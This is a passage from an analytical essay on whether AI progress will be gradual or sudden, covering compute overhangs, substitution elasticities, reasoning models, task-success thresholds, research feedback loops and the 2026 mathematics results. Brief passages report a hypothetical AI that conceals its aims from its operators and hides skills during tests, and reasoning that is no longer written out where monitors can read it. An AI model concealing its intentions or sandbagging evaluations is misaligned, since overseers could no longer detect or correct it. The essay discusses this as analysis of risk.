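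Funding has also grown in fairly small steps. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. Redwood Research estimates that spending on training grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, developers were spending half as much about nine months earlier, so someone has already funded the $X/2 project in the financing argument.

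The rewards for partial progress have been larger than even Christiano expected. In 2021 he guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings from $10 million would make $320 million a year. By 2026, AI coding tools were earning billions, but the income came from a long series of imperfect products, as his argument requires.

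Chip supply responds more slowly than funding because new factories take years to build. Second Thoughts has described how AI is running out of memory production to take over from other industries. Such a shortage lets unused capacity build up in methods that need more chips than anyone can buy, but it also slows the release of that capacity, because nobody can suddenly apply such a method at full scale. The risk of a sudden jump is greater when developers already own the chips.

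The assumption that many actors can use the spare capacity is the weakest of the five. Only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field in 2026, although several others are within months of them. If nostalgebraist is right about large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of it, despite being one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. With so few leading companies, a similar delay at all of them would leave the capacity unused.

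Leads in this industry can also last. Christiano told Yudkowsky he expected competition to reduce the large markup on Nvidia's AI chips and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. Its rivals could see the profits and had plenty of money, but they could not quickly copy its chips and software.

Developers can most easily see unused capacity in the methods they already use. Every large laboratory knows that it could train for longer, use more reinforcement learning or let a model think more before answering, and each can estimate the gain from smaller experiments. For these methods, the lack of large jumps on the ECI since September 2024 fits the market argument. Far less money goes into testing entirely different designs, and the heavy investment in existing methods is little evidence of what those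 designs would do.

Competition also makes progress gradual only in the things developers are trying to improve. Christiano writes in his essay that features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time, and he uses this to explain why evolution could produce human intelligence so abruptly. GPT-6 Astra's unexpected skill at tasks without written reasoning may be an example. Customers pay for correct answers and seldom care how much of the reasoning is written out. But the change matters a great deal to people who monitor AI systems by reading that reasoning, and they had no gradual warning of it from the market.

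## Shifts in the binding constraint

Competition can only use up spare capacity that somebody already knows how to use. If the missing input is an idea, companies can't hire it the way a bakery hires more bakers. Once someone finds the idea, a large stock of chips may become more useful at once. How much output then rises depends on how far the chips had already been making up for the missing idea.

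Suppose hardware stands at 1,000 units and algorithms at 10, and a discovery raises algorithms to 1,000. If output equals the smaller of the two inputs, it rises 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. If output is the square root of their product, it rises tenfold, from √(1,000 × 10) = 100 to 1,000. The rise is smaller under the square-root rule because the extra hardware had already partly compensated for the weak algorithms.

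Both rules are special cases of one formula, which economists call the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

output = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K and L are the two inputs, and γ (gamma) is the weight on K. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If L becomes 1% more expensive relative to K, a cost-minimising firm will raise its ratio of K to L by about σ%. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches the smaller-input rule. At σ = 1 it becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which is the square-root rule when the weights are equal. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

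With equal weights, the same discovery has these effects:

| σ | Output before | Output after | Gain from the discovery | Gain if algorithms then improve another tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100-fold | none |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1,000 | 50-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| very large | 505 | 1,000 | 2-fold | 5.5-fold |

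The release is largest when hardware and algorithms are strong complements, but it also ends soonest. With σ = 0.5, output could never pass 2,000 no matter how much the algorithms improved, because hardware would now be the binding constraint.

A large release can still be slow, because output jumps only if the scarce input jumps. If algorithms took ten years to go from 10 to 1,000, improving by 58% a year, output under the smaller-input rule would also grow by 58% a year.

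### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

AI research needs both computing power to run experiments and people to think of them, and AI models have begun to do some of the thinking. If a shortage of researchers has been the binding constraint, cheap AI models that can do their work would let laboratories get much more out of their existing chips, but if computing power has been the constraint, most of the extra ideas would be wasted because laboratories couldn't test them.

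Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a laboratory whose better algorithms let it run more AI researchers on the same chips. The quality of its algorithms, A, improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, calculated from computing power and thinking with the formula above. θ (theta) is a constant, φ (phi) describes whether discoveries get easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which the two economists consider possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits F, and an explosion requires φ to be greater than 1. They find that implausible because a human staff of constant size could then have set off the explosion without AI.

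They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they looked at how far the laboratories moved towards more computing power per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers good substitutes. They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. This gave σ = −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all. The estimates differ because the largest models kept growing, so the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages even though each calculation got cheaper.

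The data are too weak to decide between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every firm and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The one-third ratio itself also looks doubtful, because Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* found that final training runs took only a minority of research and development computing at each of three companies. The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power. A different calculation lowers it to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements.

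A 2026 review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, still calls the evidence on compute mixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each gain in capability speeds up research, rather than estimating σ. By their rough calculation, progress would accelerate without extra chips or staff if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the current effect at about 9% and rising. They add that the effect could shrink again as some other input runs short, so a period of accelerating progress could end on its own.

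A strict bottleneck can sharply limit the gains from automation. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, considers a team that spends half its time on coding and half on work that AI cannot speed up. Even if coding became instant, the team could at most double its output.

### Early hardware and late software

The largest stocks of unused hardware would build up if the software for advanced AI arrived long after the machines that could run it. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) considered this possibility when several well-known researchers expected cheap hardware to bring human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their argument. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.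 Some of the missing ideas may have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten years, because researchers need the results of one experiment before planning the next.

If hardware is the last input to arrive, the first human-level AI will need roughly the biggest computer its developers can afford. They won't be able to run a second copy, and the AI's abilities can grow only about as fast as hardware does. If software arrives last, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, so the developers can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AI would arrive smoothly if it came early and sharply if it came late. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

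This effect grows with the length of the delay. If computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, as Redwood Research estimates, the same money could run 20 times as many copies after a ten-year delay and about 400 times as many after a twenty-year delay.

Modern AI complicates both halves of the argument. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) observes that training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing power than running it. A developer who used every available chip to train the first human-level AI could therefore run many copies on the same chips, so even an early arrival could bring a sudden jump. If human-level AI arrived late, most of the hardware would already be in use for something else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI had outbid everybody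 else and rented all the rest, its supply would have grown only seven- to tenfold.

A commenter in a 2019 online discussion raised the more basic objection that a slightly worse system, with poorer algorithms or less data, could exploit the same idle hardware a little earlier than the decisive system. Another commenter replied that if this earlier system came before the key insight, it could not use the idle hardware, and if it came after, it would already have the decisive advantage over all previous systems.

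The reply works if there is only one key discovery. In the example above, a single discovery that improves algorithms 100-fold raises output 100-fold under the smaller-input rule. Two equal discoveries would each raise it tenfold, and twenty would each raise it by 26%. A system with nineteen of the twenty would produce 79% of the final output, so the objection would hold. Twenty discoveries of very unequal value could still produce a jump if one of them supplied most of the gain.

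Even a single insight tends to work badly at first. Until its discoverers find good settings, write efficient code and collect suitable data, their system will use only part of the slack. Whether this takes a week or several years matters as much as the number of insights.

### A method that needs very little computing power

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, expects something close to the single-insight case. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. He thinks AI that uses a different learning method will. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system. The whole brain's design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that same design invented farming,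 science and computers. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so he concludes that researchers are missing something important about learning.

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind will need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, even for training. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could do that in 23 days at full speed, or about 11 weeks at the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for one reasoning model. Tens of thousands of groups could afford this, and a small team would be enough to do it.

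He also thinks the step from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years over no more than two years. A single training run might be enough. Language models gain skill quickly by imitating human text, but this becomes less useful as they approach the limits of what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching human level would be the hard part, and the same process could then continue past it. None of this would require the AI to improve its own design.

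According to the market argument, somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gives a few examples of valuable ideas that people could have had many years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Nobody was spending billions of dollars to find either, so they are weak evidence about what a heavily funded search would miss. His stronger evidence is that researchers have failed to explain the cortex despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

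Ryan Greenblatt argued in a comment on the post that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Developers would run them on large clusters of chips and combine them with language models, so progress might join the existing trend. He expects someone to use a large cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also noted that language models took years of research to reach their present level, even though a 30-page guide could explain their simple core.

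AlphaZero gives some idea of how much computing power it takes to go beyond human level. Greenblatt estimated that getting from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more. He expects smaller returns once AI reaches the level of top human experts more generally, so the same improvement would take about 40,000 times more computing power.

If Byrnes is right about the starting point, these multiples are less of an obstacle than they sound. Ten chips times 300 is 3,000, which any large AI company already has. Ten times 40,000 is 400,000, which only a few companies could spare. The disagreement therefore depends on how wasteful the first working version is. Greenblatt expects it to need perhaps a thousand times more computing power than the brain and thinks closing that gap will take a while. If the method improved 4.5-fold a year, as Redwood Research estimates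 for current AI, closing the gap would take between four and five years. Byrnes thinks developers would remove most of the waste while the method still looked unimportant, helped by about 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain.

Another commenter objected that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. So the brain's learning method probably combines many separately useful innovations, and engineers who found some of them would have a partly working version. A reply compared the engineers' task to copying a finished steam engine. Inventors developed the steam engine through cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies it part by part may get nothing until the last part is in place. Byrnes accepts that partial versions of the brain's method will exist, but he thinks language models will do everything those versions can do, and do it better, so few people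 will pay attention until the method is nearly complete.

This answer implies a smaller jump as language models improve, because the new method has to outperform better models. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools of the same general kind as software libraries and search engines. But the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues review suggests that AI systems are increasingly useful for discovering better algorithms. They might find a brain-like method, if one exists, or improve existing methods enough that it is a smaller advance when somebody finds it.

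Another objection is that nothing important is missing. Several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, perform about as well as it does without clearly beating it. One commenter inferred that they all face the same limit and that most gains come from scale. The similar performance is good evidence against a large jump from another variation on current designs. It is weaker evidence against a jump from a system that learns in a different way. The figure of 30 person-years is a guess that nobody can check yet.

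### Chess programs on old computers

Researchers can measure past slack in chess because modern programs can run on old machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* examined how much hardware a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have needed to do the same. The experimenter ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower versions of itself and a range of older programs, imitating slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine.

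Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at the speed of an ordinary 486 computer from 1994. Better software could therefore have beaten him three years before Deep Blue did, without a supercomputer. At its largest, the overhang was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of progress, or 100 to 1,000 times the computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 follow-up, put Stockfish 8 at around 3,000 on a typical 1997 desktop. An estimate in the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* put a later version at 2,900 to 2,950 on a real Pentium 75.

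The slack was large, but programmers used it gradually. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best programs' ratings equal to ten or more years of progress. The largest was a four-year jump in 2008, partly due to new hardware in the contest. Many improvements separated the programs of 1994 from Stockfish, each of which could win more games on its own. Chess therefore supports the 2019 objection, at least for a problem where people can test small improvements easily.

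The experiments also show other constraints becoming binding. On very slow machines the advantage of modern software shrinks, because even a good program cannot examine many positions. Memory is another limit. Computers of the 486 era typically had 4 to 8 megabytes, while the 2020 experiment kept memory fixed at a higher level. Old hardware limits programs based on neural networks more. Leela Chess Zero needs about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, and some old machines cannot run its network at all.

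Future AI might likewise depend on a kind of chip that exists only in small numbers. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that existing hardware would then add little to the overhang until factories had made enough of the new chips.

### Reasoning models as a shift in the constraint

The reasoning models of 2024 came closer to the single-insight case. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased the computing power for pretraining a millionfold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. That growth then largely stalled. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, but soon retired the model. Developers could have used far more computing power on each answer, but their models were poor at using it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers taught models to reason at length, which made the extra computing power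 useful.

SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, comparing them separates the effect of the new training from the effect of a larger base model. In the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.8 on the ECI, and o1, released a month later, scores 142.3. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year, so at that rate the 12.5-point difference would have taken about two years. But o1-preview had already reached 135.2 in September, so the public saw the improvement in two steps. The frontier moved less than this comparison suggests, because other companies had better models than GPT-4o.

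Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measured the gain another way. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores, then used it to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about nine times as much on a set of PhD-level science questions and roughly ten times as much across several tests. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the cost of training. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, a tenfold gain is worth ten months of progress, which is close to the nine months between Epoch's two ECI trend lines when the first reasoning models appeared.

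Only part of the gain came from training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and comparing the two modes suggests that longer answers supplied about half the gain. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer, so that half requires extra computation for every question.

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found a one-off rise and a trend two to three times faster on three of its four measures, and the results were much the same under four ways of preparing the data. The analysis cannot separate the effect of reasoning training, because in the same few months developers also began to use more reinforcement learning in general and more computing power per answer.

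The three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and provide a clear training signal. Reasoning helped on most of the tests in Epoch's collection, but about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. For example, reasoning made little difference to guessing where a photograph was taken. WeirdML, the exception among the four measures, is weak evidence that the acceleration missed some abilities, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data that predated reasoning models.

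One new method thus released a lot of slack, yet capability rose by a moderate step and then climbed faster. The method already worked on a small budget and improved as developers spent more on it. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains. Companies were then working to raise spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and eventually billions. Each increase produced another model with intermediate abilities, and rivals soon released their own reasoning models.

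### The next constraint

The release of an overhang continues only until another input becomes scarce. For reasoning models, that input may be computing power for reinforcement learning, which becomes expensive once its budget approaches that of the largest training runs. In *How well does RL scale?*, Toby Ord estimates that using ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning improves performance only as much as tripling the computing power used per answer. He also cites estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in computing power per answer improves performance about as much as a 100-fold increase in training computing power.

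Together, these figures imply a steep price:

- Raising the budget for reinforcement learning from $1 million to $1 billion is a 1,000-fold increase.
- It would help as much as using about 30 times more computing power per answer.
- That would help as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining than the one before, so the whole increase would be worth half a step. The early gains were cheap because spending started low, and repeating them would cost much more.

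Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that Ord's estimate rests on little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so long answers become less of a burden over time.

Reasoning training needs difficult problems with checkable answers as well as chips, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or generate enough of these problems. Developers may also need many side experiments to learn which problems and rewards work. Suitable problems and computing power are then complements in the production rules, so a laboratory that runs out of problems gains little from buying more chips.

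So far, developers seem to have removed such limits about as fast as they reached them. The ECI frontier had not clearly slowed by September 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own scores, found that Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of even the faster trend that began in 2024. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems, which would let it scale up that stage again.

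When METR assessed Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, it saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months, according to a summary by Globaia. Its view had changed several times during the assessment, and it acknowledged that it might be missing some bottlenecks.

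## Thresholds where small gains have large effects

Even when an overhang shrinks steadily, the effect can be sudden. A system may improve for years and still be unable to finish a job, until one more improvement of the usual size lets it succeed most of the time. Another such improvement might let it speed up its own development.

### Tasks in which every step must go right

Suppose a task has n steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, then

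chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

With 50 steps, a model that is 95% reliable per step finishes 8% of its tasks, and one that is 99% reliable finishes 61%.

The change from 95% to 99% looks small, but it means a fivefold drop in mistakes, from 5 per 100 steps to 1. When mistakes are rare, the chance of finishing depends almost entirely on the average number of mistakes per task:

| Average mistakes per task | Tasks finished |
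|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 78% |

These figures are about the same for a task of 50 steps or 5,000. On a longer task, the climb starts at a lower error rate, but going from 2% to 61% still takes three halvings of that rate.

How sudden this looks depends on how fast errors fall. Under this formula, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can handle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent trend at one doubling about every four months, so three halvings would take about a year, and observers would see success rates of 14% and 37% along the way. A single new model would jump from 2% to 61% only if its error rate were an eighth of its predecessor's.

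Scores on real benchmarks have risen this quickly. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data, scores rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the climb from low single digits took two years.

The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. A model that is 95% reliable at each step but repairs four out of five of its mistakes does as well as one that is 99% reliable and repairs none. Recovery might improve more abruptly than raw accuracy, because one training method that taught a model to check its work could reduce lasting mistakes at every step. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses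 of leading systems, so there was still room for this improvement.

If a computer can check the result, the model can keep trying until an attempt passes. With an 8% chance of success each time, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the 50 answers to keep. Real attempts are less independent than this. For example, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

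### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic underlies an earlier debate about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) reported abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, including some kinds of arithmetic. Scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of score had created most of these jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only if the whole answer was exactly right. With partial credit, the same models' scores rose gradually with size.

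A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 70% of the time will get the whole answer right 17% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets 77% of answers right. Accuracy per digit improves smoothly, and anyone who tracks it can predict when whole answers will become reliable. But a bank cannot use a payment with one wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for the bank, and the steep rise in that score is a real gain in usefulness.

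By 2026, AI progress appeared smooth on broad measures, with occasional surprises on narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that overall capability has risen by a nearly constant amount each time computing power is multiplied by a fixed factor, across many orders of magnitude. GPT-6 Astra was on trend by that kind of measure, but its skill at tasks without written reasoning came years earlier than forecast.

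Other thresholds depend on what people or AI systems can do with a given level of skill. In his written discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky mentions DeepMind's programs for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other methods, unlike the original AlphaFold. He also imagines an AI system that wants to act against its operators. It has reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, and to act once it is sure of hiding everything. A smooth rise in its skill at concealment could therefore produce an abrupt change in its behaviour. A test that gave partial credit would reveal the growing skill only if the system did not hide that skill during the test.

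### Gains that cause further gains

Feedback can produce a threshold too. Suppose an improvement in AI helps researchers make another improvement r times as large, which helps them make one r times as large as that, and so on. If the first gain counts as 1, then

total gain = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), as long as r is below 1

If each gain leads to another r times as large, the total is twice the original gain when r = 0.5 and ten times the original when r = 0.9. At r = 1 each gain is as large as the one before, and the total has no limit. The same increase in r matters more the closer r is to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5 times the original gain, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10 times. An overhang with 10 points of slack could therefore eventually lead to a gain of 20 points if r is 0.5, or 100 points if r is 0.9.

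A large total gain can still arrive slowly. With r = 0.9, the first ten gains make up 65% of the total. If they come three months apart, they take more than two years to arrive, and no later gain is as large as the first. Growth just above the threshold also starts slowly. With r = 1.1, the gains double only about every seven rounds. A jump therefore requires r well above 1 or very short rounds. Short rounds are more plausible for software than for chips, because improving an algorithm doesn't require building a new factory.

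Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built at the University of Chicago in 1942, to argue that a system just below a threshold may give little warning of what happens above it. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split causes fewer than one further split on average. If it causes more than one, the pile is past the critical point and the reaction grows by itself. Yudkowsky says an almost-critical pile existed only an hour before the critical one. Earlier nuclear experiments produced hardly any net power. So the forerunners that the market argument relies on existed, but they did not produce a slightly smaller version of the same effect.

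A sharp threshold can still be predictable if somebody can measure r. Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added layers to the pile. The count climbed as r approached 1, as the formula implies, so they could work out in advance which layer would make the pile critical.

Feedback also weakens one proposal for avoiding a hardware overhang, which is to advance AI quickly so that the best systems always need most of the world's chips. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* objects that such a system might be smart enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. Before long, these could lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. The effort to prevent an overhang would then have helped to create a new one. As evidence that there is room for such gains, the page compares a modern data centre, which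 uses as much electricity as a small city, with a human, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison shows that much greater efficiency is physically possible, but not how hard it would be to achieve.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Human evolution is the main historical example of a small change in design with a huge effect. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Some human achievements, such as spaceflight, have no partial equivalent among chimpanzees.

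Christiano replies that features nobody is optimising can change rapidly. Evolution selected for descendants, not usefulness, but AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily in AI. He also thinks this explanation was plausible from the start, which limits how much the example of chimpanzees should change anyone's view of intelligence itself.

Yudkowsky answers that the example still shows something about how minds can be built. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Selecting our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another produced a brain that could also master nuclear physics. So a small change to a chimpanzee-like design must be able to make it far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for. Yudkowsky accepts that today's training methods, which pick up huge numbers of shallower patterns from data, may reach some of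 the same abilities more gradually.

The human case shows that such a step is possible, but we can't estimate from one case how likely AI developers are to come across one. The human step was also slow by AI standards, since it took many generations of small changes. Part of the effect came from feedback rather than better brains. People learn from earlier generations, and once they gained knowledge faster than they lost it, they could go from stone tools to nuclear reactors with little change in their genes. Language models are trained on that accumulated knowledge from the start, so they don't need to repeat this part of the leap.

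### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to estimate r for AI research. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, such as staff and chips. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the proportional rise in research productivity for each extra point on the ECI.
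- **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e, about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 ECI points.

This product reaches 1 at their threshold of 15% more research productivity per ECI point, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1. Their 9% estimate of the current effect comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Their estimate assumes that AI now makes research four times as productive and spreads that gain over the 16 points. This gives r = 0.56, so feedback would eventually make any gain about 2.3 times as large.

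The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, who estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary as well, from about threefold a year to the tenfold that Cunningham and colleagues cite from one study of the whole training process. Redwood Research's figure of 4.5-fold is in between. Putting these numbers into the same calculation gives a wide range for r:

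| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | AI makes research 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4.5-fold | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two highest estimates passes the threshold. But the table averages over 16 points of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. If the last 5 points had raised productivity from twofold to fourfold, r would recently have been 0.9 even with threefold algorithmic progress, and feedback would multiply any gain by ten.

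Anthropic's tests suggest that the effect is growing. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude models what to do next. A separate Claude model judged the results and preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because every case began with a human mistake, this result does not show that the AI has better judgement overall. Anthropic says people are still much better at choosing which problems to work on.

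If r does pass 1, the resulting "growth spurt", as Cunningham and colleagues call it, could end when the parts of training that AI is good at improving reach their limits. Software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient on that chip.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is a recent test of whether steady progress can have sudden results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. Assuming a straight-line trend, this is a jump of at least 33 years by the AI Impacts formula, well above its ten-year cutoff.

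The abilities behind these results had developed in visible stages. The mathematician Daniel Litt recalls that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad one year earlier (Litt, 2026, *A beginning for mathematics*). In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) remembers language models as toys in 2024, interesting toys in the summer of 2025 and astonishing by early 2026. Yet few people predicted that in November Claude and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*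 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A threshold would explain this pattern. A proof fails if any essential step is wrong, so success rises steeply as errors fall. The rise also looks steeper because the list of problems includes only those that mathematicians have failed to solve. AI could improve for years without solving any of them, then start solving many at about the same time once its ability reached the level of the best human attempts.

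The largest batch of results is evidence against another possible explanation, that companies used far more computing power on each problem. In October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined these results in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had solved 63% of the 372 problems outright and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said almost all of the results came from one AI agent given one prompt.

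Computing power probably mattered more for the most famous results. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues infer that the result took far more than three hours. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the full proof required patient prompting and that the AI's explanation of it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

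The wave may also reflect how many problems people tried. A company that gives a model 4,000 problems will find successes that nobody would have found by trying 40, and publishing them all on one day makes progress look more sudden than it was inside the company. The best test would be to give the same 4,000 problems to models from 2025, with the same computing power for each problem. If the older models solved almost none, the newer ones must have passed a threshold in ability. If they solved a hundred, much of the wave came from an ability that models already had in 2025 but nobody had tried to use.

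It is less likely that AI was only solving problems that happened to suit it, such as those that a single counterexample can settle. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results. djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Yudkowsky adds that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the sign to watch for.

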